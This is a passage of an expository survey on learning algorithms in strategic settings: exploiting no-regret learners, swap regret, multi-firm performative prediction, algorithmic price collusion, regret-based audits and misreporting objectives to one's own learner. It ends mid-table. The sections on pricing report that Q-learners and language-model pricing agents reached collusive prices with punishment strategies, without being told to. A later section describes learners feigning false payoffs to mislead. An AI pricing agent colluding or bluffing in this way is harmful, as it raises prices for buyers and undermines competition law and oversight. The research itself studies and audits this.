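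Boeken and colleagues propose, among other remedies, scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the distribution it brings about. Suppose two similar students receive the same forecast p, their outcomes y₁ and y₂ are independent, and q is the probability of the outcome given that forecast. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then averages (p − q)², which is zero for a correct forecast however uncertain the outcome is. A forecaster rewarded for keeping this product low gains nothing by making students more predictable. But the score also doesn't penalize the false claim that help is useless, because no student receives the help that would disprove it. The school could detect the error only by helping some students regardless of the forecast.

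## Can a counterpart exploit a learning agent?

A firm may use a no-regret algorithm to bid, bargain or set prices against an opponent who knows how the algorithm learns. The opponent, or *leader*, controls much of the history from which the algorithm learns and can plan many rounds ahead. The natural benchmark for the leader is its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to one strategy when the other player best responds. Against many standard algorithms, the leader can earn more than this by changing its strategy over time.

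### Multiplicative weights

One of the best-known no-regret algorithms is *multiplicative weights*. It keeps a running total U of what each action has earned or would have earned so far, and chooses action a with probability

(1 + η)^U(a) / Σ (1 + η)^U(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b and η is a small learning rate. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that with k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, setting η to √(ln k / n) keeps the expected regret per round below 2√(ln k / n). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.021. The randomness is essential, because an opponent who could predict the algorithm's choice could make that action fail every time.

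In this example η is about 0.01, so an action whose total is 500 behind the best one has a weight about 180 times smaller. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) call an algorithm *mean-based* if it rarely plays actions that are far behind. Over T rounds, whenever one action's total is more than γT below another's, the algorithm plays the action with the lower total with probability at most γ, where γ tends to zero as T grows. The class includes multiplicative weights, common versions of Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest, and EXP3, which needs only the payoff of the action it took.

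A mean-based algorithm chooses actions by their total past payoffs, regardless of when those payoffs arrived. It can therefore keep choosing an action that did well long ago over one that would do better now.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, constructed a game in which the leader can profit from this. The leader's payoff comes first, and ε is a small positive number.

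| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Up at least half the time, it earns at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses. The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

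Suppose ε is 0.1, the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

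From round 501 onwards, Mid is the best response, but the learner never plays it because Mid takes the whole second half to recover its losses from the first. The leader earns 0.9 a round, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Multiplicative weights would switch more gradually, which lowers the leader's payoff, but Deng and colleagues prove that this loss per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. The same plan works against every mean-based algorithm, and the leader doesn't need to observe the learner's actions.

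The learner earns 50 in the first half, loses it in the next 50 rounds, and finishes with 0. It has no regret, because no fixed action would have earned more than 0 against the same moves. It would have earned 550 by best-responding in every round.

Deng and colleagues also show when this kind of manipulation is impossible. If the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the learner has only two actions, a leader facing a no-regret learner can't beat its Stackelberg value by more than an amount per round that vanishes over time. A leader can secure nearly that value against any no-regret learner by playing a fixed strategy, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant.

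### A separate record for each action

*Swap regret* measures how much the learner would have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another. If the leader played aₜ and the learner played bₜ in round t, and u is the learner's payoff, then

swap regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules π, of Σ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

In the game above, the learner would have gained 450 by switching to Mid every time it played Right, so its swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is zero. With only two actions, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret, because the gain from exchanging the two actions equals the gain from always playing one plus the gain from always playing the other.

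Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret:

1. Run one copy of the algorithm for each action. The Right copy is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays Right.
2. In each round, every copy recommends a probability for each action.
3. Choose the overall probabilities so that the chance of consulting a copy equals the chance of playing its action.
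4. Report the round's payoffs to each copy, scaled by the probability of consulting it.

This defeats the leader's plan. When Left's total reaches zero, the Left copy starts recommending Right. But the Right copy has hardly any record from the first half, and Mid now earns 1 a round while Right earns nothing, so the Right copy soon recommends Mid. The Mid copy does too, and the only probabilities consistent with all three recommendations put almost all the weight on Mid. The leader then loses 2 a round until it gives up.

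The protection needs more data. With multiplicative weights in each copy, the best bound on swap regret is 2√(k ln k / n), so reaching a given level of swap regret takes k times as many rounds as reaching the same level of ordinary regret. A firm choosing among 100 prices would need 100 times as many rounds.

Deng and colleagues prove that a no-swap-regret learner concedes no more than the Stackelberg value in any such game. To see why, take all the rounds in which the learner played some action b, and count how often the leader made each of its moves in them. If another action had been much better than b against these frequencies, replacing b would have gained a lot, and swap regret would be high. So b is close to a best response to them. The leader could therefore have earned about the same by committing to these frequencies as a random mix, which by definition brings at most the Stackelberg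 value. The argument applies to each action in turn, so it also limits the overall average:

leader's average payoff ≤ V + C × (average swap regret),

where V is the Stackelberg value and C is a constant that depends on the game.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove the converse. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value in total. Low swap regret is thus exactly what a learner needs to be safe in every game of this kind. (Economists have also proposed it as a test for auditing pricing algorithms.)

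### Slow and limited protection

The constant C can be very large. In Hartline's example, both sides get nothing if the leader plays Down. If the leader plays Up, Left gives the leader 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the leader 0 and the learner ε. The learner should always play Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0, but it loses only ε by choosing Left. An average regret of r therefore allows it to play Left in a share r/ε of the rounds, so C is 1/ε.

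Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner uses multiplicative weights tuned for payoffs of up to 1. In a game of 27,700 rounds the regret bound is 0.01, which allows the learner to play Left every time. The algorithm would actually play Left in about a third of the rounds. It would take 2.8 million rounds to guarantee that the leader earns less than 0.1 a round. A business that makes a few hundred deals a year can't rely on that guarantee.

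Limiting what the leader earns doesn't ensure that the learner does well. In the game between a lender and its applicants, the lender has only two actions, so any no-regret algorithm already keeps the applicants from earning more than their Stackelberg value. But that value is 2, which they get by inflating their incomes while the lender trusts them, and the lender then earns only 1.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, look for the algorithm that earns the learner the most when the learner knows only how likely various opponents are. They show how to compute the best no-regret algorithm efficiently. This algorithm offers each kind of opponent a pattern of play it is willing to accept, and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent deviates. They also cite a finding that in some games another algorithm does at least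 as well as multiplicative weights against every opponent and better against some.

### Contracts and messages

A learner that works for pay faces the same danger. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh and colleagues, 2024) defines a *free-fall contract* as one that an employer offers for a while and then replaces with no pay. Suppose a contractor's algorithm chooses each day between careful work, which produces 80 and costs the contractor 25, ordinary work, which produces 50 and costs 10, and idling, which produces and costs nothing. The employer pays a share of the output. With a fixed share, the employer can keep at most 40 a day, either by paying 20 per cent for ordinary work or 50 per cent for careful work.

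Instead, the employer pays 50 per cent, or slightly more, for 400 days and nothing for the next 600. After 400 days, careful and ordinary work each have a total payoff of 6,000. Ordinary work then loses only 10 a day, so a mean-based algorithm keeps choosing it until day 1,000. The employer gets 40 a day while paying and 50 a day afterwards, for an average of 46. The contractor ends with nothing and has no regret, since idling would also have earned nothing.

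A human contractor would stop work much sooner than a learning agent. Braverman and colleagues defend the learner in a similar case by asking how it could know that the bad rounds are the new norm and not an anomaly. An algorithm that dropped an action after every run of bad rounds would have high regret in other environments.

A leader can also exploit a learner by controlling the information it receives. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the leader knows something the learner doesn't and decides what to tell it. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) adapts the game of Deng and colleagues so that Up and Down are states of the world, each occurring with probability 1/2. Only the leader sees the state, and it sends a message before the learner acts. The payoffs are as before, except that the leader gets 0 if the learner plays Mid in state Down.

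If the leader always used its messages in the same way, it could earn at most 0. It can earn about 1/2 a round by changing what a message means. In the first half it sends a certain message only in state Up, and the learner comes to answer it with Left. In the second half it sends this message only in state Down. The learner soon turns to Right and stays there, which gives the leader 2 in nearly a quarter of all rounds. (For state Up, the leader can switch to a new message, which the learner also comes to answer with Left.)

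A learner can prevent this by keeping its swap regret low, measured separately for each message. Lin and Chen prove that low swap regret limits the leader to roughly the Stackelberg value in contracts, persuasion and ordinary games, even if the leader knows the algorithm and has information that the learner lacks. The leader can exceed that value by at most an amount proportional to the average swap regret δ, but a leader who must allow for any such learner may fall short of it by an amount proportional to √δ. For example, if δ is 0.01, the learner might, with probability 0.1, choose an action that lowers its own payoff by 0.1, and each such choice could lower the leader's payoff by 1.

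### A buyer with private values

The protection can fail if the learner has private information. Braverman and colleagues consider a buyer who values an item at 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The seller doesn't see the current value. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and no other fixed price earns more.

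The buyer bids through a mean-based algorithm with a separate record for each value. The seller accepts only bids of 0, which never win, and 1, which always win. It charges the winner nothing for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the rest. The records then develop as follows:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer always does it.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer first gains 1/2 each time and then loses 1/2 each time. The total returns to zero only at the end, so the buyer again keeps bidding 1.
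- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4. The total reaches zero at round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800, when it always sells, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when it sells half the time, for a total of 400 instead of 300. With more possible bids and carefully timed free periods, the seller can get almost 600, which is everything the items are worth to the buyer. The same auction works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that does this to several mean-based buyers at once.

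The scheme depends on getting the buyer to bid above the item's value. If the algorithm never does, the seller can still earn 350 in this example by accepting only bids of 1/2 at first and later also bids of 1/4. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 to the end because that bid has a better record.

Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertising auctions on Bing in which most bidders' behavior was consistent with low regret. This finding doesn't show that the bidders used mean-based algorithms or that anyone exploited them. The only sign of exploitation that Braverman and colleagues mention is anecdotal evidence that minimum prices change over time in auctions with a single bidder.

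Low swap regret at each value didn't protect this buyer. It had only two bids to choose from, so its low ordinary regret at each value already implied low swap regret. We can see its mistake only by comparing its behavior at different values. When the item was worth 1/2, the buyer would have done better to stop at round 800, as it did when the item was worth 1/4. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also has no regret relative to acting as if the value were lower, and prove that no seller can earn more from it than by posting the best fixed price.

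Mansour and colleagues extend this idea to other games with private information. They measure regret over swaps of complete plans, where a plan gives an action for every possible value. If the learner has low regret of this kind, which they call *polytope swap regret*, the leader cannot get more than its Stackelberg value. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of values. With 10 possible bids, 5 values give 100,000 plans and 20 values give 10²⁰. Hartline notes that sequential games, in which players move in turn, also need a stronger condition than low swap regret.

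A counterpart facing several learners may be able to exploit them even if each has low swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of a marketplace owner who may gain by varying its behavior over time when the sellers all use such learning algorithms. They construct algorithms that remove this advantage without shared randomness between sellers, but these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. This heavy computation is unavoidable in general, because a fast way to protect the sellers would also be a fast way to compute Nash equilibria.

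### Learners that hide their payoffs

Most of these strategies require the leader to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. If the leader doesn't know which game it is playing, then whatever strategy it uses, some no-regret learner will keep the leader's payoff well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two.

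A good forecast of the learner's payoffs may not help its counterpart, because the learner can act as if its payoffs were different. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some games no strategy guarantees a leader both nearly its Stackelberg value if the forecast is accurate and no regret if it isn't.

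In the proof, the learner picks a false set of payoffs. Whenever the leader tries a strategy close to its Stackelberg strategy, the learner gives the response that would be best under the false payoffs. It can afford to do this for a while. In a game of a million rounds, pretending for 10,000 of them adds at most 0.01 to its average regret if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the same holds for swap regret. If the leader gives up during that time, it loses its Stackelberg value although the forecast was right. If it persists, it will have high regret whenever it meets a learner whose payoffs really are the false ones. (A principal could produce similar behavior by giving its own learner a false objective.)

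This worst case requires a learner designed to mislead. Bluffing is harder for an algorithm that must have low regret over every long stretch of play, because the leader can hold a strategy fixed and wait for the algorithm's true best response. Handina and colleagues show that the leader can check a forecast this way in games with two actions on each side.

A leader with an accurate simulator of the learner can run such tests in private. Against some mean-based learners, a leader may need exponentially many rounds in the number of its own actions to find a nearly optimal commitment without a simulator, but only polynomially many with one. A firm is therefore easier to exploit if it uses a standard algorithm and its objective is easy to guess.

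## What happens when several learners share a market?

Algorithms that learn from the same customers change one another's data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of several banks that each train a model to decide who gets a loan. If one bank becomes stricter, more applicants turn to the other banks, whose data then changes even though their own models have not.

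### Banks that share their applicants

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory of performative prediction to n firms. Firm i chooses a model θᵢ, but the distribution of its data depends on every firm's model. Its performative risk is

PRᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) = E[ℓᵢ(z; θᵢ)], where z is a random draw from Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ).

In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each firm's model is the best fit to the data the firm sees, so the models stay the same if all the firms retrain. In a Nash equilibrium, no firm could lower its performative risk by deploying a different model while the others keep theirs. The two equilibria differ for the same reason that stable and optimal models differ for a single firm.

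Suppose that two banks lend to the applicants in the coin example, and each bank's model has half the effect that the single bank's had. The strength of the link between payment record and default is then q = 0.2 + 0.1θ₁ + 0.1θ₂. If both banks keep retraining, both reach θ = 0.25, as the single bank did, and each bank's risk is 0.1875. In the Nash equilibrium, both use θ = 0.286 and each bank's risk is 0.1847. If they minimised their total risk together, both would use θ = 0.333 and each bank's risk would be 0.1833. Risk is higher in the Nash equilibrium than at the joint optimum because each bank ignores an externality: making defaults more predictable also helps the other bank.

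Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

√(Σ (βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)²) < 1,

where εᵢ measures how sensitive firm i's data are to all the models together. This is the single-firm condition with the firms' ratios combined. With two banks the left side is 0.2. If more banks with the same influence of 0.1 join the market, it rises by 0.1 for each of them, so the guarantee covers at most nine banks. With ten, retraining turns θ into θ + 0.2, and the forecasts grow until they reach certainty.

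The condition for a unique Nash equilibrium is stricter. The left side must be below 1/2, and a further requirement must hold. In one of the examples, this requirement means that rivals' effects on a firm's data are small compared with the firm's own. The Nash equilibrium is also harder to find, just as the optimum is harder to find for a single firm. If the firms observe only their losses, the number of rounds they need grows with the square of the number of parameters. Narang and colleagues leave open how far either equilibrium is from the best joint outcome.

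### Learning that never settles

Feedback can also work against a forecast, so that a higher forecast lowers the outcome. Piliouras and Yu (2022) model this in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* with investment funds that all forecast the same price and trade on their forecasts. A fund's influence in the model could represent its capital.

In their simulation, a forecast divides a total weight of 1 between two indicators. After each round, the learner shifts weight towards the indicator that would have reduced its error, at a speed set by a learning rate η. If all funds start alike and learn at the same rate, the weight p on the first indicator becomes

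p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))),

where L is the funds' total influence. The stable weight is 0.7. With L = 14, η = 0.01 and a start at 0.2, the formula gives 0.53, 0.65 and 0.68, and the weight approaches 0.7. With η = 0.05 it gives 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and the weight never settles.

Piliouras and Yu prove that the second kind of behaviour can be chaotic in the mathematical sense: two histories from certain starting points repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. For any given amount of influence, slow enough learning converges under mild conditions. But for any fixed learning rate, chaos appears once total influence is large enough, whether one fund holds it or many share it. In the example, the weight of 0.7 stops attracting nearby weights when L exceeds about 8.5 at a learning rate of 0.05, or about 47 at a rate of 0.01. A fund therefore can't tell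 whether its learning rate is safe without knowing how many others are trading on similar forecasts.

The long-run average of p is still 0.7. Each round lowers the logarithm of p/(1 − p) by an amount proportional to p − 0.7, and since this logarithm stays bounded, the deviations from 0.7 must cancel out over time. But over the six rounds from 0.2 to 0.47, the funds' expected squared error is on average 46 per cent higher than it would be at a constant 0.7.

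### What no-regret learning guarantees

In November 2026 Farina and Perdomo extended their result on stable mixtures to any number of firms. If every firm uses a no-regret algorithm, the history of their models forms a stable mixture, however strongly the firms affect one another's data. To reproduce the mixture, someone would have to draw a past round at random and have every firm use its model from that round. If each firm drew its own round, the combinations of models would differ from those in the history, and the guarantee could fail. Competing banks are unlikely to coordinate on a shared round, so for them the result mainly shows that no bank could have done noticeably better with one fixed model on the data that actually arose.

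The counterpart of this result in game theory is older. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint pattern of play from which no player gains by switching to one fixed action throughout. As Hartline explains, players have no regret exactly when their history of play has this property. Imagine a mediator who picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat what it did then. A player that obeys can expect its average payoff from the history, and a player that always takes the same action instead can expect what that action would have earned against the others' past moves. Obeying is at least as good for every player if and only if nobody has regret. (If the players also have no swap regret, obeying remains the better choice even after a player hears its own instruction. The pattern is then a *correlated equilibrium*.)

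None of this requires play to settle down. Hartline's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. The first player starts with rock and the second with scissors, and they take turns switching to the best response. The second player switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, and so on through all six combinations without a tie, and then the cycle repeats. Each player wins half of the rounds and averages 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random, tie a third of the time and average −2. Neither player has any regret in the cycle, since any fixed choice against the same moves would have averaged −2.

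Having no regret guarantees a principal an average of at least −2 in this game, because some fixed choice always earns that much, however the opponent plays. The cycle is better for both players, but having no regret doesn't guarantee that outcome.

In the prisoner's dilemma, as described earlier, two no-regret learners end up defecting almost all the time. If the players are sellers, and defecting means charging a low price, the result is a competitive market. The sellers earn little, and their customers benefit.

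### Better predictions and fewer choices

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that when providers compete, users can be worse off if every provider gets better data.

Suppose three video services each recommend either a film or a series to every viewer. Viewers choose a service that recommends what they want, picking at random if several do or if none does. Each service wants as many viewers as possible, and 60 per cent of viewers want a film.

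At first the services know nothing about individual viewers. The best single rule is to recommend films to everyone, which is wrong for 40 per cent of viewers. In equilibrium, two services recommend films and the third recommends series, so all viewers find what they want. The third service gets 40 per cent of the viewers, whereas it would get only a third if it also recommended films.

Then the services learn to distinguish two equally large groups. In the first, 40 per cent of viewers want a film, and in the second, 80 per cent do. The error of the best single rule falls from 40 to 30 per cent. In the first group, at least one service still recommends each option. In the second, all three recommend films, because a service that recommended series would get 20 per cent of that group instead of a third. No service now recommends a series to the viewers in that group who want one, who are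 a tenth of all viewers.

The general rule for yes-or-no predictions is that some provider serves a group's minority only if the minority makes up more than 1/m of the group, where m is the number of providers. With six services, one would recommend series to the second group. Better data hurt users by splitting them into groups whose minorities are too small to be worth serving. The providers as a whole gain nothing either, since they compete for a fixed number of users.

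The example assumes that users can tell which provider is right for them and that providers care only about market share. Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competition between simpler models on a standard set of photographs, using image features from five existing neural networks. There too, features that reduced a single provider's errors sometimes increased the errors users faced when providers competed.

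### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Many sellers already let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. The paper uses simulated markets to test whether such programs could learn to collude without anyone telling them to.

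Their sellers use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table with an estimated long-run value Q(s, a) for charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. After earning a profit π and arriving in situation s′, it updates a single entry of the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ × (the highest Q in situation s′)].

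Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. The seller usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one. The algorithms can't communicate, and they start with no information about the market. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and in each session the same sellers competed until their behaviour stabilised.

Demand in these markets follows a *logit* formula, in which buyers tend to choose the cheaper product but have tastes of their own. For example, suppose a unit costs 1 and seller 1's share of buyers is

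e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂))),

where the 1 stands for buying nothing. If the sellers compete once, both charge 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 0.22 per potential buyer. If they acted as one monopolist, they would both charge 1.92 and earn 0.34 each.

The learners' prices typically ended up somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. Prices were lower with more sellers, though still clearly above the competitive level with three or four. They also stayed high when the sellers had different costs or demand varied at random.

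Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone don't prove collusion, which economists define as a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. In the example, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while the other stays put raises its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 for one period. If the other seller responds by charging the competitive price for even one period and the first matches it, each earns only 0.22 in that period, so the cut is unprofitable unless the seller heavily discounts future profit. The trained algorithms behaved similarly, charging less for a limited time after a price cut and then gradually returning to the earlier prices.

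These learners may serve their principals well, but at the buyers' expense. In the logit example, 94 per cent of potential buyers buy at the competitive price and 73 per cent at the monopoly price. Per potential buyer, monopoly pricing gains the two sellers 0.23 in total and loses buyers 0.39, so social welfare falls by 0.16.

A practical objection is that the algorithms learn slowly, because they update one entry at a time. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. A seller that changes its price once a day would take 274 years to go through 100,000 periods, and one that changes it every minute would take about ten weeks. Calvano and colleagues chose slow learners to see what they would eventually learn, and treat the time scale as an open issue.

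### Punishment or a shared mistake

Algorithms can also reach high prices when they have no memory and so cannot punish rivals. Hartline describes several such studies. In one, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, Q-learners charged competitive prices when they received, after each period, the profit that every other price would have earned. When they received only the profit from the price they had charged, they settled on higher prices.

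The prisoner's dilemma between sellers shows how this can happen. Both earn 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 5. Suppose the two algorithms happen to raise and lower their prices at about the same times. Each then records average earnings of about 3 at the high price, because the other's price was usually high too, and about 1 at the low price, because the other's was usually low. Both therefore estimate that the high price earns more. They err by treating the other seller's price as random noise when it is correlated with their own. An algorithm that took into account what the low price would have earned against a high one would cut its price to earn 5.

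A test can distinguish the two explanations, though buyers pay the same price under either. If a researcher forces one trained algorithm to cut its price once, a rival that punishes will cut its own price in response, while a rival without memory will not react to the cut itself. Calvano and colleagues found punishment, so a shared mistake can't fully explain their result. They also consider punishment the more serious concern, because firms would soon drop software that fails to maximise their profits. But a firm that sees only the profits from its own prices may not notice that an untried price would earn more, and it has little reason to look if the mistake is profitable.

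### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most occurred around 2017. Stations that expect their margins to rise may be more likely to adopt the software. To avoid attributing those rises to the software, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption decisions made at its brand's headquarters.

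The draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reports that adoption raised margins only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, Assad and colleagues estimated in a 2020 working paper that margins rose by 28 per cent. (The margin is the difference between price and cost, so the price at the pump rose by much less.)

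Better demand prediction alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also benefit stations without competitors. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude that the software may have softened competition. The study can't establish how, because nobody outside the firms saw the algorithms. The software might punish price cuts, make correlated mistakes, or follow a rival's price more quickly than a manager would.

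### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with pricing agents built on language models. These agents also quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without instructions to collude. A language model's training text already describes markets and price wars, so the model doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. This weakens the objection that algorithms learn to collude too slowly to matter. Hartline groups the result with those in which Q-learners find collusive strategies on their own.

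Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions considerably affected how high prices went. A firm could therefore end up with a colluding agent without intending to, and an investigator who read the instructions might find nothing suspicious. This sensitivity also makes it hard to estimate from such simulations how often deployed agents would collude, because their instructions will differ from those in the experiment.

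### Auditing prices for regret

Competition law generally targets explicit agreements, but a Q-learner's code contains no plan to collude. Hartline and several colleagues developed an alternative standard that uses a seller's data instead of its intentions. A seller counts as competitive if its swap regret tends to zero. Any seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, because algorithms with low swap regret are easy to run. The standard also allows sellers to use private information about demand.

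Regret is calculated with the rival's price held fixed, so a seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation has high regret. In the logit example, if both sellers charge 1.92, one could have earned 0.07 more per potential buyer in each period by charging 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.92. This makes regret useful for an audit, which would detect the lost profit whether the high price came from fear of retaliation or from a statistical mistake.

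The auditor needs to estimate what other prices would have earned. It can do this if the algorithm sometimes tries each price and the auditor knows how likely it was to charge each one. The auditor weights each sale by the inverse of that probability, so a sale at a price that the algorithm charges in 5 per cent of periods counts twenty times. The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so it assumes the cost that makes the seller's regret lowest.

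This benefit of the doubt is also the test's main weakness. Hartline reports a simulation in which colluding sellers passed because their prices looked competitive for sellers with higher costs. In the logit example, two sellers with a cost of 1 that both charge 1.92 look exactly like competitive sellers with a cost of 1.53. An auditor would need independent information about costs to tell the two cases apart.

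The test may also need far more data than a seller produces. Suppose there are k possible prices up to a maximum of P, and the algorithm charges each with probability at least a. To pass sellers with regret up to r and fail those with regret above 2r, with an error probability of d, the number of periods needed is at most proportional to

(kP/(ar))² × log(k/d).

With ten possible prices, none above 1, each charged at least 5 per cent of the time, a permitted regret of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 85 million periods, ignoring the constant factor. This is an upper limit, and later work relaxes some of the formula's assumptions, but a shop that changes its prices daily could not supply nearly that much data.

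The test may also be unfair, because it fails sellers that have not colluded with anyone. Hartline mentions a seller that charges too much out of ignorance, and one that openly commits to a high price so that its rivals will raise theirs. Both behave uncompetitively by this definition, but whether either deserves a penalty is a legal question. An auditor could require only low ordinary regret, which is easier to achieve. However, a rival could then manipulate the seller's algorithm in the ways Deng and colleagues described, and buyers might pay more.

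California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that several firms share and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. The law probably doesn't cover sellers that each run their own learner without any agreement, like those in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

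## Should a principal give its learner the true objective?

A firm that buys software to set prices, plan output or bid for advertisements must first give it figures, such as what a unit costs to make or what a click is worth. The software, or learner, then tries to earn as much as possible according to those figures. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that a firm can often do better by giving its own learner false figures, because other firms' learners react to what its learner does.

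They describe the situation as a *meta-game* between principals. Each principal reports its parameters to its learner once. The learners then play one another for T rounds, and each minimises regret according to the figures it received. If sᵢ is principal i's true parameter and aₜ stands for the actions of all the learners in round t, the principal's payoff is

Uᵢ = (1/T) Σ uᵢ(sᵢ, aₜ).

The reports affect this payoff only through the actions. The meta-game is *manipulation-free* if no principal gains by misreporting while the others report truthfully.

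In general, no-regret learners can end up in many different coarse correlated equilibria. Kolumbus and Nisan study games in which the reported figures allow only one such equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium, so the long-run averages are the same whichever no-regret algorithms the principals use.

### Understating a cost

Suppose two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit really costs 1/2. If the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂, their learners' average outputs approach

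q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

With truthful reports, each firm produces 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each earns 1/36. Now let the first firm report x while the second stays truthful. The first produces 1/2 − 2x/3, the second produces x/3, and the price is 1/2 + x/3. The first firm's true profit is therefore

(x/3)(1/2 − 2x/3),

which is largest at x = 3/8. Its learner then produces more than the true cost justifies, but the rival's learner cuts its output from 1/6 to 1/8, and this more than makes up for the loss.

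The second firm can do the same. Each firm's best report is 1/2 minus a quarter of the other's report, so in equilibrium both report 2/5.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

The firms are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn less than they would if both reported truthfully, but a firm that returned to the truth alone would earn 0.018 instead of 0.02. Buyers benefit from the lower price, and social welfare, which includes their gains, rises from 0.111 to 0.120. The firms could earn 1/32 each if both reported a cost of 5/8, but each could then earn more by lowering its report.

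A firm with a large cost advantage can raise its profit by reporting a cost below its true one to its learner. If the true costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the lower-cost firm does best to report 0.2. The other firm's learner then stops producing, and the lower-cost firm's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.120. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that two-firm games of this type are manipulation-free only if one firm would produce nothing under truthful reports or both firms have zero costs.

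### When both sides gain

Misreporting the objective to a learner can also help both principals. Suppose a supplier's learner chooses the quality of each delivery, and a buyer's learner chooses the size of each order. In each pair of payoffs, the supplier's comes first.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
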